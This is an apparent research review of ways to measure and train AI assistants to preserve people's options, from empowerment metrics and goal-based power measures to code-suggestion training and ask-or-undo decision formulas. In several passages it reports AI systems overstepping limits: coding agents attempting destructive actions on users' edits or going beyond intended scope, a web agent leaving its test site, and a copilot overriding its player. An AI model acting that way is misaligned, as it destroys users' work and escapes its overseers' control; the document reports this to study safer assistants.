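Four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes give 2 bits of empowerment, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. Removing one action leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and so does making one action lead to the same outcome as another. If every action has the same outcome, or the outcome is purely random, empowerment is zero. Unreliable actions give values in between. If Maya has two buttons and each produces the other's outcome one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

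Because of the logarithm, losing one of two options lowers the measure by a whole bit, while losing one of a thousand lowers it by about 0.0014 bits. The measure therefore strongly protects someone who has few options left, but does little to protect the voice message from Maya's grandmother, which is one file among thousands.

The number also depends on what somebody records as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if you look only at the page, but different results if you also feel your hands move. A program that recorded the colour of Maya's van would count a red van and a blue van as different outcomes, so the problem of near-duplicates would return.

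### Effective empowerment

*Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, explains that empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. This makes empowerment hard to compute. Four actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences, and a program has to know where each one leads and then search for the best probability distribution over them.

*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and what follows, so a program can estimate it from records of her behaviour without searching over other ways she could act. People who control more of their surroundings, or can reach more states, will generally score higher, according to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

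Effective empowerment gives very little weight to options the person seldom uses. If Maya picks each of four vans equally often, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If she takes the red one 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, it is 0.24 bits, although all four are still available. A tax record she will need once in three years would add almost nothing. This is a serious fault for an assistant that is supposed to practise restraint, because the things people most regret losing are often things they rarely use.

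### Assistants trained to empower people

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added the person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward, which covered general duties such as avoiding collisions:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

Du and colleagues first tested this on a small grid, where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. In the hardest version, blocks surrounded the person on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 paths and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. They compared it with assistants that guessed the goal from the person's moves.

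| What the assistant worked from | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| The goal itself | 100% | 1.91 |
| Two candidate goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, with no goals | 100% | 4.8 |

Guessing was much quicker when the right goal was one of two candidates. When it wasn't, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, so the assistant learned nothing new, and the two stayed stuck until time ran out.

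The same researchers then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that couldn't see the flags. Empowerment took too long to compute during play, so they used a rough substitute, simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra term. The copilot trained with the term had learned to steady the craft, which made steering easier. When the weight $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the game, so a copilot rewarded mainly for keeping the craft controllable gains little by landing. An assistant with too strong a preference for open options might similarly override Maya and avoid finishing her notice letter.

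Estimating someone else's empowerment usually requires a simulator. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for measures that an assistant could learn by watching the other agent. *Discrete choice* counts the states that agent can reach within a set number of steps. *Entropic choice* measures how unpredictable the agent's later state is, and *immediate choice* measures how unpredictable its next action is. In one test, the other agent had to go through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. Across three environments, the assistants did about as well as those explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better.

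Entropic choice leaves out the subtraction in the formula for mutual information, so it counts random outcomes as choice. If a van firm gave Maya one of four vans by lottery, her entropic choice would be 2 bits and her empowerment would be zero. The two measures agree only when each action has one possible result.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used neural networks to estimate effective empowerment in larger settings. One network is given a situation and a human action, and learns to recognise which future states followed, among decoys taken from other moments. A second network does the same without being given the action. The difference between their scores shows how much the action changed what came later, and the assistant receives it as its reward.

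On the grid with two blocks, the new method eventually matched AvE but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did far better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method on three kitchen layouts in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
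|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferring the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| AvE | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred rewards never did much better than random moves, and it did much worse in the cramped kitchen. So the results are good evidence that the new method helps, but weaker evidence that it works better than inferring what people want. The tests also used simulated people rather than real ones.

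Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on a person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, but people care a great deal about a few outcomes and are indifferent to most others.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) adapted the networks to text, where the same situation can be worded in many ways. It measured the agents' own influence, not their users', but anyone measuring users' options from text would face the same difficulty. On three of four kinds of web-browsing task, agents with higher estimated influence tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The estimate also rose when an agent typed a valid password that gave it access to an administrator's panel.

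In one failure, a model kept leaving the test site for the real internet, so it reached many new states and had a high estimate while failing its tasks. In another, small models in a customer-service test made up invalid commands, and the varied error messages they got back counted as influence. By this measure, an app with four buttons that each gave Maya a different error message would give her 2 bits of influence.

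### Influence that serves no goal

Exact empowerment has the same fault, so better estimates wouldn't fix it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two assistants for a person who might have any of four goals and has three steps to act. One gives her seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each step she can flip one or do nothing, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. The other lets her attain her goal, whichever it is, at any step. That makes $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ histories (including the one where she does nothing), or 3.70 bits. An assistant maximising empowerment would therefore give her the switches.

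Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they intended. Suppose two buttons on Maya's screen read "keep the flat" and "give notice", and someone has wired them the wrong way round. Her action still determines the outcome, so her empowerment is 1 bit, as it would be with the correct wiring. But if she trusts the labels, she will get the wrong result every time.

### Counting attainable goals

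In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) base their measure of power on people's goals instead. They revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which also adds up the power of several people. Calculating one person's power takes two steps.

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants, such as every state in which Maya has a flat in the new city. Her capability $C_g(s)$ is 1 if the current state $s$ is already in that set, and 0 if everything has ended without her attaining it. Otherwise,

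$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1, and the average assumes that she is pursuing $g$ with her usual skill and mistakes. In other words, $C_g$ is her chance of attaining the goal, reduced a little for each step it takes. It resembles the quantities in relative reachability and AUP, except that it describes the person and not the agent.

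Her power is then

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. With $\zeta = 2$, four goals that she could attain for certain give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Four goals with a chance of 0.5 each give $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$, the same as one certain goal.

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called their use of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". By August 2026 they had a set of conditions from which most of the formula follows.

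| Condition | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to. A better chance at any goal raises the score. A goal with the same chance in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. Impossible goals add nothing. | A sum with one term for each goal |
| Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score. | Terms that grow faster than the chance itself |
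| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change how situations rank. | Terms of the form $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ above 1 |
| If two parts of life don't affect each other, their scores add up. | The logarithm |

The last condition is easy to check. If Maya can have any of four flats and any of three vans, she has twelve combinations, or $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits, which is the sum of 2 bits for the flats and 1.58 for the vans. If she can't afford every combination, her choice of flat can limit her choice of van, and vice versa, so she has fewer than twelve combinations.

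Heitzig and Potham chose other parts of the formula. The conditions on $C_g$ allow a family of formulas, and they picked the simplest. They favour $\zeta = 2$ because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes for certain then scores $\log_2 k$, and one who gets each outcome with probability $1/k$ whatever she does scores $-\log_2 k$.

A measure that ignores which goals the chances belong to is hard to accept for a personal assistant, because it gives Maya's photographs the same weight as the colour of her van. More strangely, the reliability condition means that an assistant trained on this measure could gain by closing one of her options. Suppose she has applied for two flats and has a 50% chance of getting each, so her score is $\log_2(0.25 + 0.25) = -1$. If her assistant could make one flat certain by withdrawing her application for the other, her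 score would rise to 0, even if the flat it gave up was her favourite.

### How many flats to show

Because $C_g$ depends on how a person really behaves, a longer menu can lower her score. Suppose Maya chooses from a list of flats in which each entry fulfils a different goal, and she is $b$ times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other one. With $k$ flats on the list, she picks correctly with probability $b/(b + k - 1)$. Each extra flat adds a term to the sum and shrinks all the others. The best length is

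$$k = \frac{b-1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $b = 10$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is nine flats.

| Flats shown | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 1.06 |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 |

By this formula, the best list has nine flats, but Maya would pick the wrong one from it 44% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and any fairly large $b$, not just $b = 10$, a person choosing from the best list picks correctly only a little over half the time. Setting $\zeta = 4$ would cut the list to three flats and raise Maya's chance of choosing correctly to 83%, which seems closer to what people want from an assistant.

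These results are theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests with real people to later work. The model also assumes that every wrong flat is equally tempting and that Maya can't change her mind afterwards, so the number nine shouldn't be taken literally.

### Assistance games

The main rival approach has the assistant work out what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an *assistance game* as one in which a human and an assistant act together to maximise the same reward function. Only the human knows that function, so the assistant has to learn about it from her actions.

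Suppose Maya's assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that she plans to move back within a year. She then asks it to find a storage unit near her old flat. If 60% of people who plan to return would ask for that, but only 10% of people leaving for good would, the chance that she plans to return rises to $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 72\%$. The assistant now has a good reason to ask the landlord about subletting.

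An assistant that can narrow down the goal like this will usually do better than one that only keeps options open. In the block experiment, it got the person to her goal in about half as many steps, and it doesn't waste effort on options she has no use for. But it needs the right goal among its candidates, and there can be enormously many. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about $10^{400}$ possible reward functions. Heitzig and Potham also doubt that people have fixed goals for an assistant to find, since what people want changes and their behaviour often fits several explanations.

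The argument for ignoring goals is weaker for a personal assistant than it was on the grid, where the person couldn't speak. Maya can say she wants a flat near her new office, and an assistant that still treated every neighbourhood alike would be irritating. Measures that cover many goals are more useful for what she hasn't mentioned or doesn't know yet, such as which of her files she will need in three years.

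Du and colleagues noticed that the two approaches could cover for each other. When the guessing assistant had blocked the real goal, switching to empowerment would have made it move the block away. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a way to combine them, which is to weight each goal by the probability $p(g)$ that the person has it:

$$I_p(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} p(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

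If every goal is equally likely, this measure ranks situations exactly as the original does. As the assistant learns more about the user, the likelier goals count for more, and if it became certain of one goal, it would pursue only that one. The designer can control how strongly the assistant favors the likelier goals by adjusting how fast it learns and forgets.

Suppose giving notice now gives Maya a 95% chance of a new flat and no chance of keeping the old one, while waiting gives her a 70% chance of the new flat and a 90% chance of keeping the old one. With equal weights and $\zeta = 2$, waiting scores higher on the combined measure. Once the assistant is about 66% sure that she wants the new flat, giving notice scores higher. An assistant that maximised her chance of getting what she wants would wait until it was 78% sure. The combined measure's preference for reliability therefore leads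 the assistant to give up the old flat when it is less sure of what she wants, which is surprising for a measure designed to preserve people's power.

The weights $p(g)$ should cover Maya's likely future goals as well as what she wants today. Otherwise the assistant has no reason to protect things she might come to want, which was the strongest argument for keeping options open. No goal with a real chance of mattering should fall to zero because of a few things she did last week.

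### What the measures need to get right

All these methods depend on a model of the world, which the assistant is either given or learns from experience. Claude Code's mistake about the folders was an accident, but Heitzig and Potham warn that training could also produce errors that increase the assistant's reward. An assistant rewarded for Maya's power would have an incentive to believe that her landlord was sure to take her back.

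The list of goals distorts the score when it divides some parts of life more finely than others. Suppose Maya's list has one goal for keeping a home and fifteen for different vans. Losing the home would lower her score from 4 bits to 3.91, while losing every van instead would lower it to 0. Empowerment has a similar problem even though it uses no list of goals, because somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as different. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state of the world a goal. This removes the separate list, but the score still depends on how finely the states are described.

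Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs no model of the world. A company could compare how often its users got what they wanted with how often they would have got it by chance. Someone would still have to record what each user wanted, and a goal that a user had given up on wouldn't show up in the records as a loss.

The measure also has to account for the possibility that Maya loses the assistant's help, which matters if, for example, the assistant holds the only password to her files. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests including a small chance, at every step, that the assistant stops working. Giving Maya the password would then raise her score.

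The assistant can harm her by overestimating or underestimating her competence. If it estimates that $b$ is 100 when it is really 10, it will show her 99 flats, and she will pick the one she wants about 9% of the time. If it estimates that $b$ is 2, it will calculate that a list of one flat gives her as much power as she can use, and it would then be choosing her home for her.

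## How have language-model assistants been trained to preserve options?

The empowerment-trained assistants described so far moved blocks, steadied a spacecraft and cooked in a video game. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the same idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. They started from the common complaint that such assistants suggest long blocks of code, which programmers accept and then spend time repairing because the assistant got one assumption wrong. They wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when it reached a decision the programmer should make.

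### Finishing only the predictable text

Their method, Empower, prepares training examples in four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The assistant will see only the text before the cut.
2. Go through the text after the cut one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and have a language model estimate how likely each token was, given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and stop just before the product falls below a threshold.
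4. Fine-tune the assistant to write the text up to that point.

Write $\ell_{1:n}$ for the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ for the language model's estimate. The length of the suggestion is then

$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

where $\eta$ sets the threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$, the whole suggestion has to be at least 80% likely. Nobody has to rate any suggestions, and the assistant doesn't have to work out what the programmer is trying to do. The model that estimates the probabilities never sees the problem she is solving.

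The same rule would work on a letter. Suppose Maya once wrote "My last day in the flat will be 30 June", and the cut falls after "day". With invented probabilities:

| Next word | Probability of this word | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| flat | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| will | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| be | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| June | 0.50 | 0.08 |

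With the 80% threshold, the assistant learns to write "in the flat will be" and leave the date to her. With $\eta = 4$, the threshold drops to about 6%, and the assistant learns to fill in the date too. Ellis and colleagues used $\eta = 0.32$ in their simulations and $\eta = 4$ in their study with real people, so the assistant that people tried guessed much more readily.

### Why predictable text has low empowerment

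Effective empowerment measures how much a person's actual actions tell us about what happens later. Here the action $a$ is the next token the programmer writes, and $\ell^+$ is the text that exists later on:

$$I(a;\ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(a \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(a \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(a \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The subtracted term can't be negative, so her influence can't exceed $H(a \mid \ell_{1:n})$, which measures how unpredictable her next token is. When what she will write is easy to predict, writing it gives her almost no influence over the result. Empower has the assistant write the predictable text, so that she resumes typing where her choice makes a difference.

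The method estimates unpredictability as $-\log_2$ of the probability of the one token the programmer wrote. This is correct on average but can be far off in a single case. If Maya answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, her answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The estimate is 0.15 bits when she writes "yes" and 3.32 bits when she writes "no", so the supposed upper bound is too low nine times out of ten.

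I think a bigger problem is that predictability is a poor guide to importance. A variable's name can be hard to guess but hardly matter, so the assistant stops unnecessarily and does little harm. Acting on a choice that is predictable but important can do more harm. Suppose Maya nearly always clicks "yes" when her computer asks whether to delete a file. An assistant trained this way would predict her next "yes" and click it for her, even the one time she would have noticed that the file was her tax record. Effective empowerment gives little weight to options a person seldom uses, and Empower inherits this fault.

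In a code editor the fault does little harm, because the programmer sees each suggestion and can reject it. But Ellis and colleagues also hope to use the method for agents that automatically take actions a person would predictably take. Such an agent could close an option before the person had a chance to object.

### Did shorter suggestions do the work?

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant using 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Gemma, a language model from Google, wrote one solution to each problem, and these solutions stood in for human-written text. Gemma also played the programmer in the main simulated test, which used 554 contest problems. In each round, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to ten tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

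| Assistant model | Empower | No extra training | No extra training, suggestions capped at 10 tokens | Fine-tuned to write the next 10 tokens | Fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 8.8 |

Each figure has a standard error of one to two percentage points, so Empower's lead is clear. The capped assistants give some evidence that brevity alone doesn't explain this lead, since it got suggestions accepted without improving the programs. With Llama as the assistant, Gemma accepted 65% of the capped suggestions and 67% of Empower's, but it solved almost three times as many problems with Empower.

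The advantage was less consistent when a larger Llama model played the programmer. Empower solved far more problems than the capped assistant with two of the three assistant models (28.2% against 15.6%, and 24.9% against 17.4%), but with Qwen3 8B the difference was within the margin of error (21.8% against 19.8%). Fine-tuning on continuations of random length, from 1 to 30 tokens, did worse than Empower with all three.

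The study with real people doesn't separate the two explanations as well. Eighteen participants each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One was Llama trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, capped at 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues had picked this pair after a pilot in which people tended to like these two best.

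| | Empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

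The 78% is 14 out of 18 people (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03, which is still decent evidence for such a small group. The difference in acceptance was also significant (p = 0.0002), but the difference in relevance wasn't (p = 0.24).

Empower made fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and they were about half as long. Multiplying the number of suggestions by their average length gives roughly 9,000 characters of suggested text per person for Empower and 27,000 for the other assistant. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. The deletion figures fit this explanation too. Participants deleted less text per accepted suggestion with Empower because its suggestions were shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted a larger share of the text they took from Empower, about 22% compared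 with 16% for the other assistant.

A comparison with an untrained assistant whose suggestions were about 44 characters long would have tested this, but the study didn't include one. The simulations suggest that choosing *where* to stop has some value beyond stopping early. We don't yet know whether people would notice the difference.

Neither study measured the options that matter most for Maya. Passing tests within a session doesn't show that the programmer can change the code next year, or that she understands it well enough to want to. The human participants could delete anything they had accepted. Gemma could only add to the program, but it saw every suggestion before accepting it. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about what such an assistant would do if it could take an irreversible action by itself.

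### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI has trained its programming agents to avoid destroying users' work. These agents often work in a folder that the user is also editing. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the task. An innocent request such as "clean the folder" can also lead an agent to delete files permanently.

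OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company responded. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and kept making edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received a reward if it did not revert those edits during the run. In Maya's case, this would be like training an assistant to rearrange a packing list while a simulated sister keeps adding to it, and rewarding the assistant if her additions survive.

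This reward is much simpler than those in the low-impact literature. Attainable utility preservation has to estimate what an agent could still achieve under other goals, whereas a program can check whether an edit survived by comparing two versions of a file. That makes the reward practical for a large training run but also narrow, since it directly protects only the changes that the simulated user makes during the run. Baude's syllabus was already on his computer when Claude started renumbering his pages, so training with a reward like this would have protected it only if the agent had learned a more general lesson.

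An agent could also protect every edit by doing nothing, so this reward needs to be paired with one for finishing the task. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card how it balanced the two. It also added instructions to its command-line tool for the model to raise conflicting edits with the user before continuing, so the training, the instructions or both may have protected the tool's users.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary instructions in their prompts. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting people's work even without those instructions, while also making the model more autonomous. The largest version avoided overwriting work slightly less reliably than its predecessor.

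Moving the caution from the prompt into the model benefits users because a company that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.6 gets the trained behaviour even if it never thinks to write cautionary instructions. However, changing trained behaviour takes more training, whereas OpenAI can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. For actions such as payments, OpenAI kept some of this flexibility by training the model to follow whatever confirmation policy its prompt contains.

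The same card reports that in programming tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. So a model can be fairly good at preserving a user's edits and still do other things the user never asked for. This is a reason to doubt that training against one side effect teaches general restraint.

OpenAI describes much broader training for its next main model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The company says it taught Astra to be careful with consequential actions, penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in training, and worked through examples of common sense for an agent acting in the world. The card's alignment section doesn't mention simulated users making conflicting edits, so OpenAI may have dropped that training or kept it as a small part of a larger set.

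In programming work, OpenAI found that misbehaviour mostly came from over-eagerness and from treating every action as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it. An agent with that habit will keep finding new ways to cause side effects, and no list of protected edits can anticipate them all, which may be why OpenAI wanted broader training. That training hasn't solved the problem permanently either. Later in September, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the company was holding back Astra's successor because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

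### What users' ratings reward

Most assistants also learn from people's judgements of their answers. Developers commonly train a *preference model* to predict which of several responses people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward when training the assistant. Whether this protects a user's options depends on what people approve of and when they are asked.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used conversations with Claude to study disempowerment, rather than options as such. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They leave for future work the cases where AI narrows the range of actions open to people. By their definition, an assistant that erased Maya's laptop at her clear and considered request wouldn't disempower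 her, but one that talked her into wanting it erased would, even if it kept a copy.

Some of the reported cases involve irreversible actions. In about 50 instances, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and many later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A language model rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

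Approval was well below average when the conversation showed that someone had actually acted or judged against their own values. The researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, which almost guaranteed low ratings, so the result doesn't show that people approve until they see the damage and then change their minds. Approval stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

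The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Some people may want to hand over their decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

They then tested a preference model directly. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably produced one. For each, they generated 32 replies and used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards.

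Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Increasing N, the number of replies it chose from, barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The model therefore behaved much more like one that ignores disempowerment than one that always avoids it. If 40% of replies to a prompt are disempowering, a model that ignores this would pick one about 40% of the time for any N. A model that always avoids them would pick one only when all N replies are disempowering, which happens 2.6% of the time for N = 4.

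This is better than expected from the raw ratings, since training on them could have made things worse. But the prompts were artificial and the grader was unreliable. It sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

The study didn't test whether these results apply to options, but I find it plausible that they do. Users rate an assistant's work before most of its consequences appear. If one assistant erases Maya's laptop in a minute and another spends an hour copying her files first, she may well prefer the quick one that evening. If she needs a tax record from those files three years later, her rating won't reflect it. Training on immediate approval would therefore penalize the second assistant for the delay without rewarding it for saving the record. Sharma and colleagues suggest collecting judgements that take long-term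 outcomes into account, and building empowerment into the preference model.

### Written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents discuss irreversible actions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, lists the reversibility of a harm among the factors Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude does on its own, so the constitution suggests that Claude keep working by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It calls for special caution just before a potentially destructive action, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then.

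OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec puts more weight on permission. An agent should work within a scope the user has agreed to, including which side effects are acceptable, and should prefer approaches that are easy to reverse.

The two documents would mostly lead to the same behaviour in Maya's move. An assistant following either would copy her files before wiping the laptop, or check with her first. Both treat reversibility as one consideration among many, so neither requires an assistant to give Maya as many options as it can.

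Such a text can affect a model only through training data or the prompt. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often generate training examples from these documents. Anthropic has said that Claude itself uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible replies. OpenAI taught Astra its Model Spec through "a large and varied set of examples" of how the principles apply in real situations. For example, a developer could generate hundreds of tasks like Maya's and reward the replies that best follow the principle about reversible approaches.

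This approach can cover situations that nobody thought to build a special reward for. But it relies on somebody, usually another language model, to judge whether a reply follows the principle, and that judgment can be wrong. If an assistant says it made a backup, a judge that reads only the transcript may approve without checking that the backup opens. It is also hard to tell how much the principles contribute. The Astra card compares the model with earlier ones that differ in many other ways, so its results can't isolate the effect of the worked examples.

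### What nobody seems to have trained

Restraint has been trained more directly than the other two versions of the proposal. OpenAI rewards models for leaving edits alone, which trains them to avoid one kind of change, and its penalties for unauthorised actions extend this restraint to many others. Preference, which means choosing the way of doing a task that leaves the user more options, appears in both companies' written principles, so models learn it only from examples and a judge's opinion of those examples.

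Empower is harder to classify. Its stated aim is enlargement, bringing people sooner to points where they have many choices, but it teaches the assistant when to stop writing, which is closer to restraint. Training on users' ratings has none of the three aims.

Existing training lacks a reward based on what the user can still do after the assistant has finished. OpenAI's simulated user could be adapted to provide one. After the assistant cleared the laptop, a simulated Maya would make a second request, such as finding an old tax record or cancelling the van because her job fell through. The assistant would earn reward for both tasks. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method gave gridworld agents a similar incentive, but it required a list of every state the agent might later have to reach. A language model could generate plausible requests instead.

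The choice of those requests would matter. If simulated users came back only for things they had lost, the assistant would learn to keep a copy of everything, including the photographs Maya wanted destroyed. Some users would therefore have to come back to check that their files were really gone, and others to complain about the bill for a refundable van booking they never cancelled.

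## When should an assistant ask first, make the step undoable, or simply act?

Suppose Maya's assistant is clearing her old laptop and is about to delete a folder of letters. There is a small chance $p$ that she wouldn't want this, in which case she loses something worth $L$. The assistant can delete the folder at once, ask her first, or copy the folder to a drive before deleting it. Asking costs $c$ in interruption and waiting. Copying costs $d$ in extra effort, and if she turns out to want the letters, getting them back costs $u$. The expected costs are

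$$\text{act: } pL \qquad \text{ask: } c \qquad \text{make it undoable: } d + pu$$

The table uses invented figures in pounds: $L = 500$, $c = 3$, $d = 1$ and $u = 20$.

| Chance that the step is unwanted | Act | Ask | Make it undoable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.50** | 3 | 1.02 |
| 2% | 10 | 3 | **1.40** |
| 20% | 100 | **3** | 5 |

With these figures, acting is best when $p$ is below about 0.2%, and asking is best when it is above 10%. In between, the assistant should make the copy. Asking Maya can reveal only what she already knows, whereas waiting for her employer's answer would provide information she doesn't have yet.

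The formulas make both precautions look better than they are, because people approve things by mistake and notice losses late. Let $m$ be the chance that Maya approves a step she doesn't want, and $n$ the chance that she notices a mistake only when it is too late to undo. Then

$$\text{ask: } c + pmL \qquad \text{make it undoable: } d + p\,[(1-n)u + nL]$$

At $p = 2\%$, asking is worse than simply acting once $m$ is above 70%. The undoable step is better than simply acting until $n$ reaches about 90%. If Maya always answers questions correctly, though, the undoable step is better than asking only when $n$ is below one in six. So it matters a lot where the copy goes. If she won't look for her tax record for three years, a trash folder that empties after 30 days is hardly better than deletion.

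The assistant also has to estimate $p$, and it will estimate badly if it has misunderstood its situation. Suppose it estimates $p$ at 0.1% when the true value is 2%. The expected loss from simply acting is then 10 instead of 0.50. Making a copy first, so that the step can be undone, reduces the expected loss to 1.40. If the 0.1% estimate was right, making the copy adds only 0.52. This is a good reason for the assistant to make steps undoable by habit when doing so takes little effort, even when its own estimate suggests there is no need.

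### How many times to ask

Asking twice might seem safer than asking once. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out when it is. A person wants a robot to do either A or B, and each time she answers, she gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$. The robot commits to acting once she has given an order and confirmed it $k-1$ times. If she contradicts herself, they start again. Each answer takes one time step, and $\gamma$ is the discount for each step. The robot picks the $k$ that gives the highest value of

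$$\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right)}$$

The top line covers the case where she answers correctly $k$ times in a row. The inner bracket on the bottom line is the chance that she contradicts herself and they have to start again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives these scores:

| Chance of a wrong answer | No confirmation | One | Two | Three |
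|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.985** | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | **0.856** | 0.830 |
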